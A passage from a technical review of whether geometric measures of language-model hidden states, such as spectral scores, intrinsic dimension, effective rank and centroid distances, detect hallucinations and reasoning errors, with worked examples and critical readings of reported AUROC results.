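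In a second test, Chou and colleagues used pretrained networks from PyTorch, a software library that offers older and newer versions of the same architectures. The newer versions are more accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The two measures together gave a prediction for 14 of the 20 pairs about which version would perform better on nine other data sets. These predictions were right in 92 of 126 cases (73%). Choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy was right in only 37% of cases across all 20 pairs.

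This advantage is smaller than it looks, because geometry favoured the older version in 13 of the 14 pairs, and always choosing the older version would have been right in 85 of the 126 cases (67%). If the newer versions share a training method that hurts transfer, the 14 pairs mostly test that one difference repeatedly.

The geometric measures predicted correctly in 81% of cases for the convolutional networks but in only 44% for the three vision transformers, the models here most similar to language models. When Chou and colleagues kept the original classes and corrupted the images with noise or blur instead, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

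## Whether unlabelled measurements reveal wrong answers

Training a classifier to detect errors requires answers already marked as right or wrong. Many researchers have therefore looked for geometric measures that need no examples of errors. They usually assume that representations scatter more, or lie further from the usual ones, when a model processes a false statement. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, meaning fluent statements that are false or unsupported.

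### The spread of one answer's token vectors

The cheapest detectors need only one pass through the model. Their input is a matrix H with one row for each of the m tokens in the question and answer, taken from a single layer. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, examine two measures of this kind. One is the hidden score, which Sriramanan and colleagues introduced in a 2024 detector named LLM-Check:

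hidden score = (1/m) log det(HHᵀ)

The table HHᵀ contains the dot products between all pairs of token vectors, and its determinant is the squared volume of the box that the vectors span. The other measure, matrix entropy, applies the usual entropy formula to the eigenvalues of the same table, without subtracting the mean. For two tokens at (4, 2) and (4, −2), the hidden score is 2.77 and the entropy is 0.50. If the second token moves to (4, 1), the vectors become more alike, and the hidden score falls to 1.39 and the entropy to 0.06. Doubling the length of every vector raises the hidden score by 1.39 but leaves the entropy unchanged.

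If a false answer adds conflicting information to the representations, both measures should rise. Yeats and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct with 400 multiplication problems, 70 dates of historical events and 80 tasks that involved counting repeated words. They put each answer in a template sentence, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." They created errors by changing the number, then fed the text to the model and recorded its hidden states. They also tested an attention score, which measures how much each token attends to itself. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

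| Questions and size of error | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, off by 1–9 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Multiplication, off by 100–999 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| History, off by 21–50 years | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Counting, off by 3 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| All three pooled, largest errors | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Each figure comes from whichever layer gave the highest AUROC, so even these results are somewhat optimistic. The best layer for the hidden score was layer 30 in multiplication but layer 16 in history.

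The measures respond to other faults, sometimes in opposite directions. The researchers simulated incoherence by repeating the answer up to four times with inconsistent numbers. On the pooled questions, matrix entropy detected the most repetitive cases with an AUROC of 1.00, while the hidden score ranked almost all of them below the correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.03. Flagging answers with high hidden scores would therefore catch some arithmetic errors but miss nearly all the incoherent answers.

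### Why pooling hid the errors

The scores differ much more between subjects than between right and wrong answers within a subject. A short calculation shows how much damage this does. Suppose the three subjects contribute equally and their scores don't overlap at all. When a wrong and a right answer come from different subjects, the subject alone then decides which scores higher, and the wrong answer wins half the time. Such pairs make up two thirds of the total, so

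pooled AUROC = ⅓ × (average AUROC within subjects) + ⅔ × 0.5

The hidden score averages 0.71 within subjects. From that average, the formula gives a pooled value of 0.57, which matches the measured value. For matrix entropy the formula gives 0.56, which also matches the measurement. The match is partly luck, because the best layers differ, but it suggests that the detector still works within multiplication after pooling, and that it fails on the pooled data because one threshold has to serve all three subjects.

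Yeats and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each answer with altered versions of itself. They added −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the answer, ran the model on all six versions, and calculated

normalised score = (score of the original − mean of the six) / standard deviation of the six

The subject affects all seven scores about equally, so comparing them cancels its effect. A right answer should score lower than its altered versions, while a wrong answer should score about the same as them, since most of them are wrong too. This comparison raised the AUROC of both hidden score and matrix entropy to 0.96 on the pooled questions with the smallest errors.

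The correction requires six extra passes, a way to find the part of the text that contains the answer, and suitable alternatives to it. Alternatives are easy to produce for a number but harder for a name or an explanation. The same passes would give the model's probability for each version, but the study doesn't test whether comparing those probabilities would work just as well.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers wrote the errors. They argue that the model cannot distinguish this text from its own, so its hidden states should resemble those of natural errors. But a model's own wrong answers are usually ones to which it assigned a high probability, whereas a number inserted by someone else may stand out because the model predicted a different one. The 0.96 is therefore good evidence that geometric measures can detect a conflict with the model's predictions, but weak evidence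 that they can detect its own mistakes.

Results are much lower on errors that language models made. In *D-Score*, Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) had three models read texts from FAVA-Annotation, a collection of model outputs in which people marked factual errors. The hidden score's AUROC was 0.57 to 0.58. Their own measure counts the singular values of the token matrix that are at least 1/τ of the largest, for a chosen τ. With τ = 4 and singular values of 10, 6, 3 and 1, the count is 3. The measure's AUROC was 0.63 to 0.67, compared with 0.53 to 0.54 for perplexity. On summaries from another collection, RAGTruth, it was 0.57 to 0.62. These figures also use the best layer for each model, and Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that long or complex texts could raise the count.

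They expected the measure to work best on errors that the model can recognise. When they kept only the false texts that Llama-3-8B called hallucinations when asked, the AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73. This fits their explanation, but the result has limited practical value because asking the model would have caught every error in that subset.

### Local intrinsic dimension

Another approach compares an answer with the answers to other questions. Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, had Llama-2 answer 2,000 questions from each of four data sets. For each answer, they took the last token's vector from a middle layer, found its 500 nearest neighbours among the other answers, and used the Levina–Bickel formula to estimate the local intrinsic dimension at that point. To correct for uneven density, a refined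 version repeats the estimate with different numbers of neighbours and extrapolates to a distance of zero. The method needs no labels to choose the layer, because it takes the one just after the layer with the highest summed dimension.

Yin and colleagues expected wrong answers to have a higher dimension because they mix the structure of the human-written question with that of text the model invented. On the trivia questions, the estimated dimension was 8.7 for right answers and 12.0 for wrong ones. Without example answers in the prompt, the refined detector had an average AUROC of 0.746 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.764 for the 13-billion one. The best competing method, semantic entropy, had 0.694 and 0.736. It samples several answers, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. With five example answers in the prompt, the detector's advantage almost disappeared,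 and on one data set semantic entropy outperformed it with the larger model.

The detector may work because it picks out outliers, rather than because it measures local dimension. In the earlier example, neighbours at distances of 1, 1.5 and 2 gave a Levina–Bickel estimate of 2.04. If the point lies further out, with the same gaps between distances of 10, 10.5 and 11, the estimate rises to 14.1. Outliers therefore tend to receive high estimates whatever the local dimension. Two of the paper's results support this reading. The detector worked best when the neighbours included nearly the whole data set, so the estimates were hardly local. It also kept an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77 when all the neighbours came from a different data set.

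### Disagreement between sampled answers

If a model doesn't know the answer to a question, repeated sampling should produce different answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, sample ten answers to each question and, for each answer, take the last token's vector from the middle layer. They compute the effective rank of the ten vectors from the unsquared singular values, without centring the vectors. The result is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and 10 if they have equal length and are at right angles to each other.

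Wang and colleagues interpret the effective rank as the effective number of different meanings among the answers. This is too literal, because ten equally long vectors with a cosine of 0.9 between every pair would have an effective rank of 5.8, even though they point in similar directions. The effective rank can still be useful for comparing sets of answers, since more varied answers should give a higher value.

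They compared the method with several others on four question sets. The table gives the average AUROC for each model. Eigenscore is the covariance measure from INSIDE, and P(False) is the probability the model assigns to its answer being false when asked to judge it.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.764 | 0.755 | 0.777 |
| Eigenscore | 0.762 | 0.752 | 0.771 |
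| Semantic entropy | 0.759 | 0.750 | 0.774 |
| P(False) | 0.678 | 0.729 | 0.707 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.616 | 0.657 | 0.637 |

Effective rank came first in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, but it never led the best alternative by more than 0.008. Sampling 20 answers instead of 10 made a bigger difference, raising effective rank's average for Llama-2-7B from 0.764 to 0.783 and Eigenscore's by a similar amount. Unlike semantic entropy, effective rank needs no second model to compare meanings, so it took about two seconds less per question.

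Sampling several answers seems to matter more than the geometric formula. When Wang and colleagues measured effective rank across neighbouring layers within a single answer, the AUROC was only about 0.57. They argue that the randomness of one generated answer hides missing knowledge, which shows up as disagreement between answers. By the same logic, methods that rely on this disagreement will miss an error that the model repeats every time.

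These results also depend on how answers were labelled. Both Yin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was at least 0.5. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the answer shares with the reference, so a correct but wordy answer can score below 0.5. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE labels with GPT-4o mini's judgements, which agreed much better with human raters. The table gives average AUROC on three question sets.

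| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE labels | Llama-3.1-8B, judge's labels | Mistral-7B, ROUGE labels | Mistral-7B, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Hidden score | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |

With the better labels, all three geometric measures fell behind semantic entropy in both models. This comparison used a different version of effective rank from Wang and colleagues, so it does not directly refute their results, but it makes them doubtful until someone reproduces them with better labels.

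*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison, covering 17 data sets and four main models. It used five sampled answers per question and a language model as the judge. On question answering, the spectral measure Eigenscore did worse than perplexity, a basic confidence score, in every model (AUROC 0.59 to 0.64, against 0.67 to 0.76). On writing code, Eigenscore did better than perplexity in three of the four models and reached 0.77 in Llama-3.2-3B.

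### Distance from a reference set

If errors are outliers, one could measure their distance from known good cases, which requires examples of good cases but none of errors. Du (2026), in *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, measures this distance before the model generates any text. The method averages the last-layer vectors of all the tokens in a prompt, subtracts the mean over all prompts, and measures the cosine distance from the result to the centroid of the answerable prompts.

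Du wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one element. One pair asks for the next prime after 29 and after the largest prime. A factual pair asks for the currency of Japan and of Atlantis. The code prompts ask what a Python expression returns, and one expression in each pair raises an error or never finishes. The table gives the range over three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. "Refusal" is a search for words such as "undefined" in the model's reply, and "disagreement" compares five sampled replies.

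| Prompts | Pairs | AUROC, distance | AUROC, refusal | AUROC, disagreement | p-value for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 0.78–0.84 | 0.63–0.73 | 0.30–0.62 | below 0.0001 |
| Code | 30 | 0.77–0.82 | 0.63–0.85 | 0.37–0.50 | 0.008–0.155 |
| Facts | 10 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.55–0.75 | 0.00–0.47 | 0.36–0.57 |

Du concludes that the method works for structured mathematics but not for facts. An impossible operation may move a prompt out of the tight cluster of mathematical questions, whereas a question about Atlantis has the same form as one about Japan. The test used only ten factual pairs, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

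The AUROC values are probably too high because each answerable prompt helps form the centroid it is compared with, which brings the centroid closer to it. Subtracting the overall mean strengthens this bias, which also explains the odd results for code. Du centred the code prompts separately, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable prompts, so the centroids of the two groups had to point in opposite directions. If 60 vectors of equal length at right angles to each other were split at random into two groups of 30 and treated the same way, the groups' average distances from the centroid would differ by 0.26. The measured differences for code were 0.29 to 0.41. Du's permutation test recomputes the centroid after each shuffle, so the p-values account for the bias, but the AUROC values do not. The result for mathematics is still highly significant, though a separate reference set would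 probably give a lower AUROC.

Du acknowledges that the distance may also reflect unusual wording. In a smaller set of 20 mathematical pairs, the difference was greatest at layers 2 to 5, where representations are still close to the input words. One supposedly unanswerable prompt, which asks for 17 times the current number of Jupiter's moons, mixes arithmetic with astronomy but has an answer.

An unanswerable prompt also doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Llama gave false answers to 10 of 20 such prompts, gave partial answers to 5 and refused 5. The two prompts furthest from the centroid in Qwen were also among the furthest in Llama, but Qwen correctly refused them while Llama gave false answers. The distance describes the prompt but doesn't measure how the model has learned to respond to it, which the outcome depends on.

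Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, tested whether distance from a reference set of correct answers reveals a model's own wrong answers. They generated 1,000 versions of each of 300 problems in mathematics, finance and engineering by changing names and numbers. For each problem, they averaged the hidden states over each answer's tokens and used 200 correct answers to other versions as the reference. The Mahalanobis distance from this set detected Llama-3.1-8B's errors with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.80, while the answer's perplexity did no better than chance, at 0.44 to 0.48.

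However, counting the fewest token edits needed to turn an answer into one of the reference answers did nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78. Most correct solutions to the same problem probably look alike, so an answer whose text differs from them is more likely to be wrong. The hidden-state method also requires 200 correct answers to nearly the same problem, which are rarely available for ordinary questions.

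### What a modest detector is worth

How many of a detector's warnings are correct depends partly on how common errors are, which AUROC does not measure. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a detector flags 30% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. It flags 30 wrong answers and 180 right ones, so only 14% of its 210 flags are correct. Used as the only score, this yes-or-no flag has an AUROC of 0.55, close to the pooled results for hidden score and matrix entropy.

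The table applies the same calculation to better detectors. The D-Score rows use the lowest and highest detection rates on FAVA-Annotation when the detector wrongly flags about 5% of correct texts. The last two rows assume that the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread.

| Detector | Errors flagged, of 100 | Right answers flagged, of 900 | Share of flags that are errors |
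|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 30% of wrong and 20% of right answers | 30 | 180 | 14% |
| D-Score, Llama-2-7B | 13 | 45 | 22% |
| D-Score, Llama-3-8B | 18 | 45 | 29% |
| AUROC of 0.76 | 26 | 45 | 37% |
| AUROC of 0.96 | 80 | 45 | 64% |

A detector can look more useful on a benchmark than it would be in practice if the model gets more answers wrong on the benchmark than in ordinary use. If 500 of 1,000 answers were wrong, 60% of the answers flagged by the detector in the first row would be errors. If only 100 were wrong, it would flag 210 answers, of which 30 (14%) would be errors, compared with about 21 errors in 210 answers chosen at random. It would miss the other 70 errors.

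## Whether distance to the centroids of correct and incorrect answers reveals errors

Measures that use no examples of errors have to assume that wrong answers have unusual representations. A researcher who has answers marked right or wrong can drop that assumption and check whether a new answer's representation is closer to the average for right answers or the average for wrong ones.

### The nearest-centroid rule

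The method has three steps:

1. Collect answers marked right or wrong, and record one vector for each, usually at the answer's last token in a chosen layer.
2. Average the vectors in each group to get two centroids.
3. Score a new answer's vector h by how much closer it lies to the centroid of the right answers.

With squared distances, the score is

‖h − c_wrong‖² − ‖h − c_right‖² = 2h · (c_right − c_wrong) + constant

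Suppose the invented group A holds right answers and group B wrong ones, so the centroids are (5, 2) and (5, −2). A new answer at (6, 0.5) has squared distances of 3.25 and 7.25, so its score is 4 and the rule counts it as right. The length of h cancels out of the formula, so only its position along the line between the centroids matters. A fair test needs answers that were not used to compute the centroids, as Du's experiment illustrates.

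### Two centroids for TruthfulQA

Cho and colleagues tested this rule on 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The first version of their paper covered nine models and gave somewhat different figures. Their main data set was TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They fed the models right and wrong answers, recorded the last token's vector, and tested the detectors on questions not used to fit them.

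The table gives AUROC for three of the models. The unlabelled features are vector length, an outlier score, the local intrinsic dimension and two similar measures. "Projected centroids" means centroid distance after partial least squares reduces the vectors to eight directions.

| Model | Best unlabelled feature | Raw difference of means | Projected centroids | Trained linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
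| GPT-2 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Across nine models, the raw difference of means had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.91, while the unlabelled features had 0.51 to 0.62 in the three models above. Most of the improvement therefore comes from having labels. The raw method needs every coordinate rescaled to the same variance. Without this, GPT-2's AUROC was 0.47, probably because a few large coordinates dominated the distances.

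Using 32 directions instead of the best number lowered AUROC from 0.76 to 0.62 in GPT-2, but only from 0.951 to 0.939 in Qwen2.5-14B. The best range of two to eight is approximate, since AUROC peaked at 12 directions in a separate test on Qwen2-7B, with eight almost as good.

Distances to the two centroids match a trained probe only when the labels have also been used to choose the space in which those distances are measured. With a yes-or-no label, the first direction that partial least squares finds is exactly the difference between the two centroids, so using only that direction gave the same AUROC as the raw difference of means, to three decimal places, in all nine models. Further directions can help only by accounting for coordinates that vary together within each group, much as Mahalanobis distance does. Adding them raised AUROC by 0.057 on average.

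The centroid method needs few labels. On GPT-2, 25 labelled answers gave an AUROC of 0.69, which the paper reports as 90% of the AUROC with all the data. Guessing would reach about 65% on that measure, because its AUROC is 0.5. With 25 labels, the improvement over guessing was about 70% of the improvement with all the data. On Qwen2-7B, AUROC rose from 0.78 with 25 labels to 0.91 with 400, and with 400 labels centroids did slightly better than logistic regression.

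Cho and colleagues also checked whether the detector relied on the style of the answers. Answer length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.54. When they put phrases such as "Simply put" before the answers to new questions, the detector still scored 0.93. But adding these phrases leaves the wording of the answers unchanged, so the test cannot rule out that the true and false answers in TruthfulQA are worded differently.

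### Whether the direction affects what the model writes

A direction can separate right from wrong answers without affecting how the model answers. To test whether the probe's direction has an effect, Cho and colleagues added it to every token's vector while Qwen2-7B answered 617 new questions. The strongest shift towards correctness lowered the error rate from 56% to 52%, and the strongest shift the other way raised it to 61%. The difference between the two was 9.1 percentage points, compared with less than one point for random directions.

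In five other models, the swing in error rate ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. The smallest swing was in Gemma-2-2B, where two control directions moved the error rate by 3.1 and 4.5 points the opposite way, so the effect is no larger than the noise. The study also graded answers by counting words shared with the reference answers, so a change in vocabulary could improve the scores. The evidence for an influence on errors is good in the Qwen models and weaker elsewhere.

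Two further tests are less informative about the model's behaviour because they alter stored vectors and never run the model on them. The first removed a single direction, after which AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51 in five models. Another procedure, which removed 32 directions in turn, left AUROC between 0.58 and 0.75, so the fall to chance seems to depend on the method. The second test swaps a few rotated coordinates between right and wrong examples and checks whether a classifier's prediction flips. It worked best with one to five dimensions.

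### Supplied answers and familiar questions

The high AUROC values were measured on answers that the model did not write itself. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, distance to the centroids detected wrong answers supplied to Qwen2-7B with an AUROC of 0.957, compared with 0.688 for answers the model chose itself. As with the errors that Yeats and colleagues wrote, much of what the detector picks up may be conflict between the supplied answers and the model's own predictions. Cho and colleagues also had the model write free-form answers to 300 questions, but give no AUROC for these because their two automatic graders disagreed too often.

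Centroid distance outperforms output-based measures only for misconceptions. For Qwen2-7B, the table compares centroid distance with P(True), the probability that the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether an answer is correct.

| Data set | P(True) | Centroid distance |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| SciQ (school science) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.93 | 0.91 |

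TruthfulQA's questions were chosen to elicit confident errors, which is the worst case for any measure of confidence. On the other three data sets, asking the model works about as well as measuring its hidden states and requires no labelled examples.

A detector fitted to TruthfulQA also works poorly on other data. The next table gives the average AUROC on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER for detectors trained on TruthfulQA alone or on several data sets other than the one being tested.

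| Model | TruthfulQA itself | Others, trained on TruthfulQA | Others, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |

Across eight models, detectors trained only on TruthfulQA averaged 0.39 to 0.66. Joint training raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models but barely helped the GPT-2 family. The averages exclude HaluEval, a collection of generated hallucinations, on which the detectors trained only on TruthfulQA scored below chance (0.18 to 0.47).

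When trained on HaluEval itself, the detector reached 0.98 even in GPT-2, where it reached only 0.58 on SciQ. The gap is more plausibly due to differences in wording or length between HaluEval's right and wrong answers than to GPT-2's knowledge, which is unlikely to be so much better for HaluEval's facts than for SciQ's.

Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, give further reason to suspect such cues. They measured centroid distance in six models and report the best layer for each data set. On the multi-step questions of MuSiQue, centroid distance separated the two groups perfectly at layer 1 of Llama-3.2-1B, where the model has done little more than encode the words. On HaluEval's questions, it reached 0.98 and 0.99 at layer 3 of two Llama models.

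Their results also vary widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.57 on HaluEval's questions, though with a twentieth of the examples. On TruthfulQA, it scored 0.94, compared with 0.77 for Llama-3.2-3B. No model scored above 0.69 on HaluEval's summaries. Cherukuri and Varshney suggest that errors collapse towards one region when a question has a single answer, but not when many answers are valid. As a causal test, they moved the vectors of factual answers towards the centroid of hallucinations. A classifier then rated those vectors more likely to be hallucinations, but this was almost inevitable because it had been trained to separate the same two groups.

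### Distance to facts the model has learned

Distance can also be measured to a separate centroid for every known fact, rather than to one centroid for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to recall five-digit codes for 1,600 invented entities. They computed each entity's centroid by averaging its last-layer vectors over several wordings of the question. Their score is the distance from a new question's vector, taken just before the model writes the first digit, to the nearest centroid. They describe each centroid as the middle of a basin, a region that the model's computation draws its state into when it recalls a fact.

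The trained model invented a code when asked about an unknown entity, often with high confidence. The distance detected these inventions with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.968 for the entropy of the next digit. A distance threshold that caught every invention would reject no correct answers, while an entropy threshold that did so would reject 99.5% of them, because about 13% of the inventions had almost no entropy.

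The correct answers in this test concern the same entities that supplied the centroids, so their vectors lie near a centroid. The score therefore measures whether a question concerns a fact on a known list. That is useful when such a list exists, but few applications have one. On 196 ordinary factual questions, with no added training, distance scored 1.000 and entropy scored 0.622. On TruthfulQA, distance scored 0.858 and entropy scored 0.656.

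The measure is much weaker at detecting errors about facts the model knows. When the prompt gave an entity a different code from the one in the model's weights, no geometric score detected the resulting errors with an AUROC above 0.75. In 96% of these cases, the centre nearest the vector just before the first digit belonged to the right entity, and the answer went wrong after that point.

### Past successes and failures in reasoning

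*CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test on new errors that models made themselves. The models write out their reasoning between two markers before answering. For each solution, *CLUE* subtracts the hidden states at the opening marker from those at the closing marker in every layer, to remove the effect of the prompt and keep the change that the reasoning produced.

They averaged these changes separately over 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions to older mathematics problems, which gave two centroids. They classified a new solution as correct if its change was closer to the correct centroid than to the incorrect one, using Euclidean distance averaged over layers. Residual vectors grow longer with depth, so the late layers probably dominate this average.

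The test problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 64 solutions to each problem. In the table, "constant guess" is the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome. The AUROC uses only the method's yes-or-no predictions, so it equals the average of the detection rates for correct and incorrect solutions.

| Model and test | Constant guess | CLUE | AUROC of the verdict |
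|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 80.9% | 0.80 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 85.2% | 0.85 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 81.1% | 0.70 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 75.4% | 77.7% | 0.75 |

The verdicts clearly contain information about new errors. For Polaris-4B, however, they are only about two points more accurate than always guessing that a solution is correct, because most of its solutions are. Some of the signal may reflect how hard each problem is, since hard problems produce more wrong solutions.

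Ranking the solutions to a single problem removes that possibility. For Nemotron-1.5B on AIME 2024, a majority vote among all 64 solutions was right on 56.7% of the 30 problems, and a vote among the 16 solutions nearest the success centroid was right on 70.0%, a gain of four problems. For the stronger DeepSeek-8B, the method gained one problem on each AIME test and tied with DeepConf, which ranks solutions by the model's confidence.

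The results are poor outside mathematics. On WebInstruct, which includes physics, law and finance, new centroids gave an accuracy of 60.4% for Nemotron-1.5B and 59.2% for Polaris-4B. Nemotron's test solutions appear to divide into 1,263 right and 2,737 wrong, in which case calling every solution wrong would be 68% accurate.

The ranking also helped little or not at all in two models trained by imitating solutions rather than by reinforcement learning. Liang, Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning separates the clusters because it penalises wrong answers. That is plausible, but they compared only four models, which differ in other ways too.

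### Finding the step where reasoning fails

One verdict on a whole solution doesn't show where it went wrong. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, average the last-layer vectors within each reasoning step and look for the first step that departs from the usual path. They project each step onto 16 directions chosen to separate first errors from correct steps. They then combine the position z with its change since the previous step and the change in that change:

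φ = (z, Δz, Δ²z)

The score is the cost of transporting this point to the cloud of correct steps, a quantity from the theory of optimal transport. For a single point, the cost is simply the average squared distance to the cloud. In its simplest form, this equals

‖φ − μ‖² + tr Σ

where μ is the cloud's centroid and Σ its covariance. The second term is the same for every step, so ranking steps by transport cost is the same as ranking them by distance to a centroid.

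Alvarez and Baheri built two detectors on this idea. The first, called the "teacher", computes features of position and movement, and had an AUROC of 0.91 on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions with marked errors. But it centres each solution on the mean of that solution's correct steps, which requires the labels it is supposed to predict, so they present it as a diagnostic tool and not a usable detector.

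Even as a diagnostic, the teacher's signal is probably inflated. If a solution has n correct steps and all its steps are drawn independently from one distribution, the expected squared distance from the centre is proportional to 1 − 1/n for correct steps and 1 + 1/n for wrong ones. With three correct steps, the expected squared distance would be twice as large for wrong steps, even though both kinds come from the same distribution. The same bias would appear in every model and data set, which may be why the teacher transfers so well between them.

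The "student" is a recurrent network that learns to imitate the teacher from raw hidden states, and it needs no labels for new solutions. On held-out ProcessBench solutions, its AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.68 for a linear probe and 0.57 for token entropy. However, it identified the first wrong step in only 34% of cases, compared with 46% for entropy.

The student's AUROC fell from about 0.94 to between 0.33 and 0.59 when it was trained on one model's hidden states and tested on another's. This is unsurprising, because separately trained models need not use the same coordinates for the same information. A more serious weakness is that AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.63 on data sets left out of training.

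### Addition errors between clusters

Errors can be located more precisely in arithmetic because every intermediate quantity is known. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems that each involved adding three ten-digit numbers, and recorded the last-layer vector before each digit of the answer. The vectors formed ten clusters, one per output digit, and each cluster contained smaller groups for carries of 0, 1 or 2. Correct cases lay mostly in the middle of these groups, while errors lay mostly in the sparse regions between them and were usually off by one.

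Wen and colleagues explain this with a continuous quantity that they call the carry potential. If the next column to the right adds up to 14 and the one after it to 11, the potential is 14/10 + 11/100, or 1.51. Rounding down gives the true carry of 1. They propose that the model estimates the potential with some noise and then rounds it, so errors should be common just above or below a whole number. For a potential whose fractional part is δ, the predicted error rate is

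P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where σ is the size of the noise and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The best fit was σ = 0.05, which accounted for 80% of the variation in error rates. With that value, the error rate is 42% when δ is 0.01, 2% when δ is 0.1, and practically zero halfway between whole numbers.

This curve is fitted to known errors. It also needs no hidden states, because the potential is computed from the digits in the problem. The map of clusters likewise locates errors after the outcome is known. A probe trained to tell right digits from wrong ones tests detection more directly, and it was 82.4% accurate on balanced data. Other probes reached 98.8% for the output digit and 94.9% for the correct digit. Wen and colleagues attribute the first probe's lower accuracy to the gradual transition between clusters, which leaves no sharp boundary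 between right and wrong.

They also tried to correct errors as the model wrote. One probe reads the sum of the current column and another estimates the carry potential. If no plausible carry makes the column sum agree with the model's digit, the method replaces the digit. This raised per-digit accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6%. Using the true carry instead of the estimate raised it to 96.0%, so the carry estimate is the main weakness.

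### Geometry or a simple classifier

The nearest-centroid rule is a linear classifier. Its weights are the difference between two averages, whereas logistic regression finds its weights by minimising errors on the training data. Labels determine both the centroids and the directions in which Cho and colleagues measure distance, although they call this kind of detection "geometric rather than learned". A fair comparison is therefore with other classifiers trained on the same labels, which perform about as well.

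On Qwen2-7B, giving correct and incorrect answers separate covariances raised AUROC only from 0.913 to 0.921, and splitting each group into two or three clusters lowered it to 0.89 or 0.90. These results suggest that correct and incorrect answers each form a single cloud, and that the two clouds have similar shapes but different centers. Transfer between data sets is poor because the direction of the shift between the clouds changes with the kind of question. This description therefore applies to answers to TruthfulQA rather than to correctness in general.

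Geometry would matter more in practice if knowing the shape produced a better error detector than a generic classifier. *CLUE* doesn't test this, since it compares centroids with a language-model judge and with confidence, but not with a classifier trained on the same 20,000 solutions. Wen and colleagues do make such a comparison, and got 89.1% accuracy by replacing each digit with the output of a probe for the correct digit, compared with 89.6% for the check that uses the relation between column sums and carries.

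## What geometry adds once confidence, length and topic are known

Geometry is useful for detecting errors only if it adds information beyond simpler signals such as confidence, length and topic. Researchers can test this by removing a simpler signal's effect and checking whether geometry still predicts errors, or by checking whether predictions improve when they add a geometric score to that signal.

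### Partial correlation and residualisation

Suppose a geometric score correlates 0.5 with error and 0.6 with low confidence, and low confidence correlates 0.7 with error. If confidence were the only link between the score and error, their correlation would be 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. Partial correlation measures what remains:

(0.5 − 0.6 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 0.08 / 0.57 = 0.14

Residualisation gives the same number. It fits a straight line that predicts the geometric score from confidence and subtracts the prediction from the actual score, then does the same for error. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of residuals.

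Geometry adds very little to the prediction of error once confidence is known, with a partial correlation of 0.14. Confidence alone accounts for 49% of the variance in error, and adding geometry raises this to 50%, although geometry alone accounts for 25%.

Controlling for confidence removes only what the chosen measure of confidence captures. Suppose a geometric score has a correlation of 0.42 with error but adds no information beyond the model's true confidence, so the partial correlation controlling for true confidence is zero. If half the variance in the researcher's measure of confidence is noise, that measure's correlations with the score and with error fall to 0.42 and 0.49. The partial correlation then rises to 0.27, which could be mistaken for evidence that the score adds independent information.

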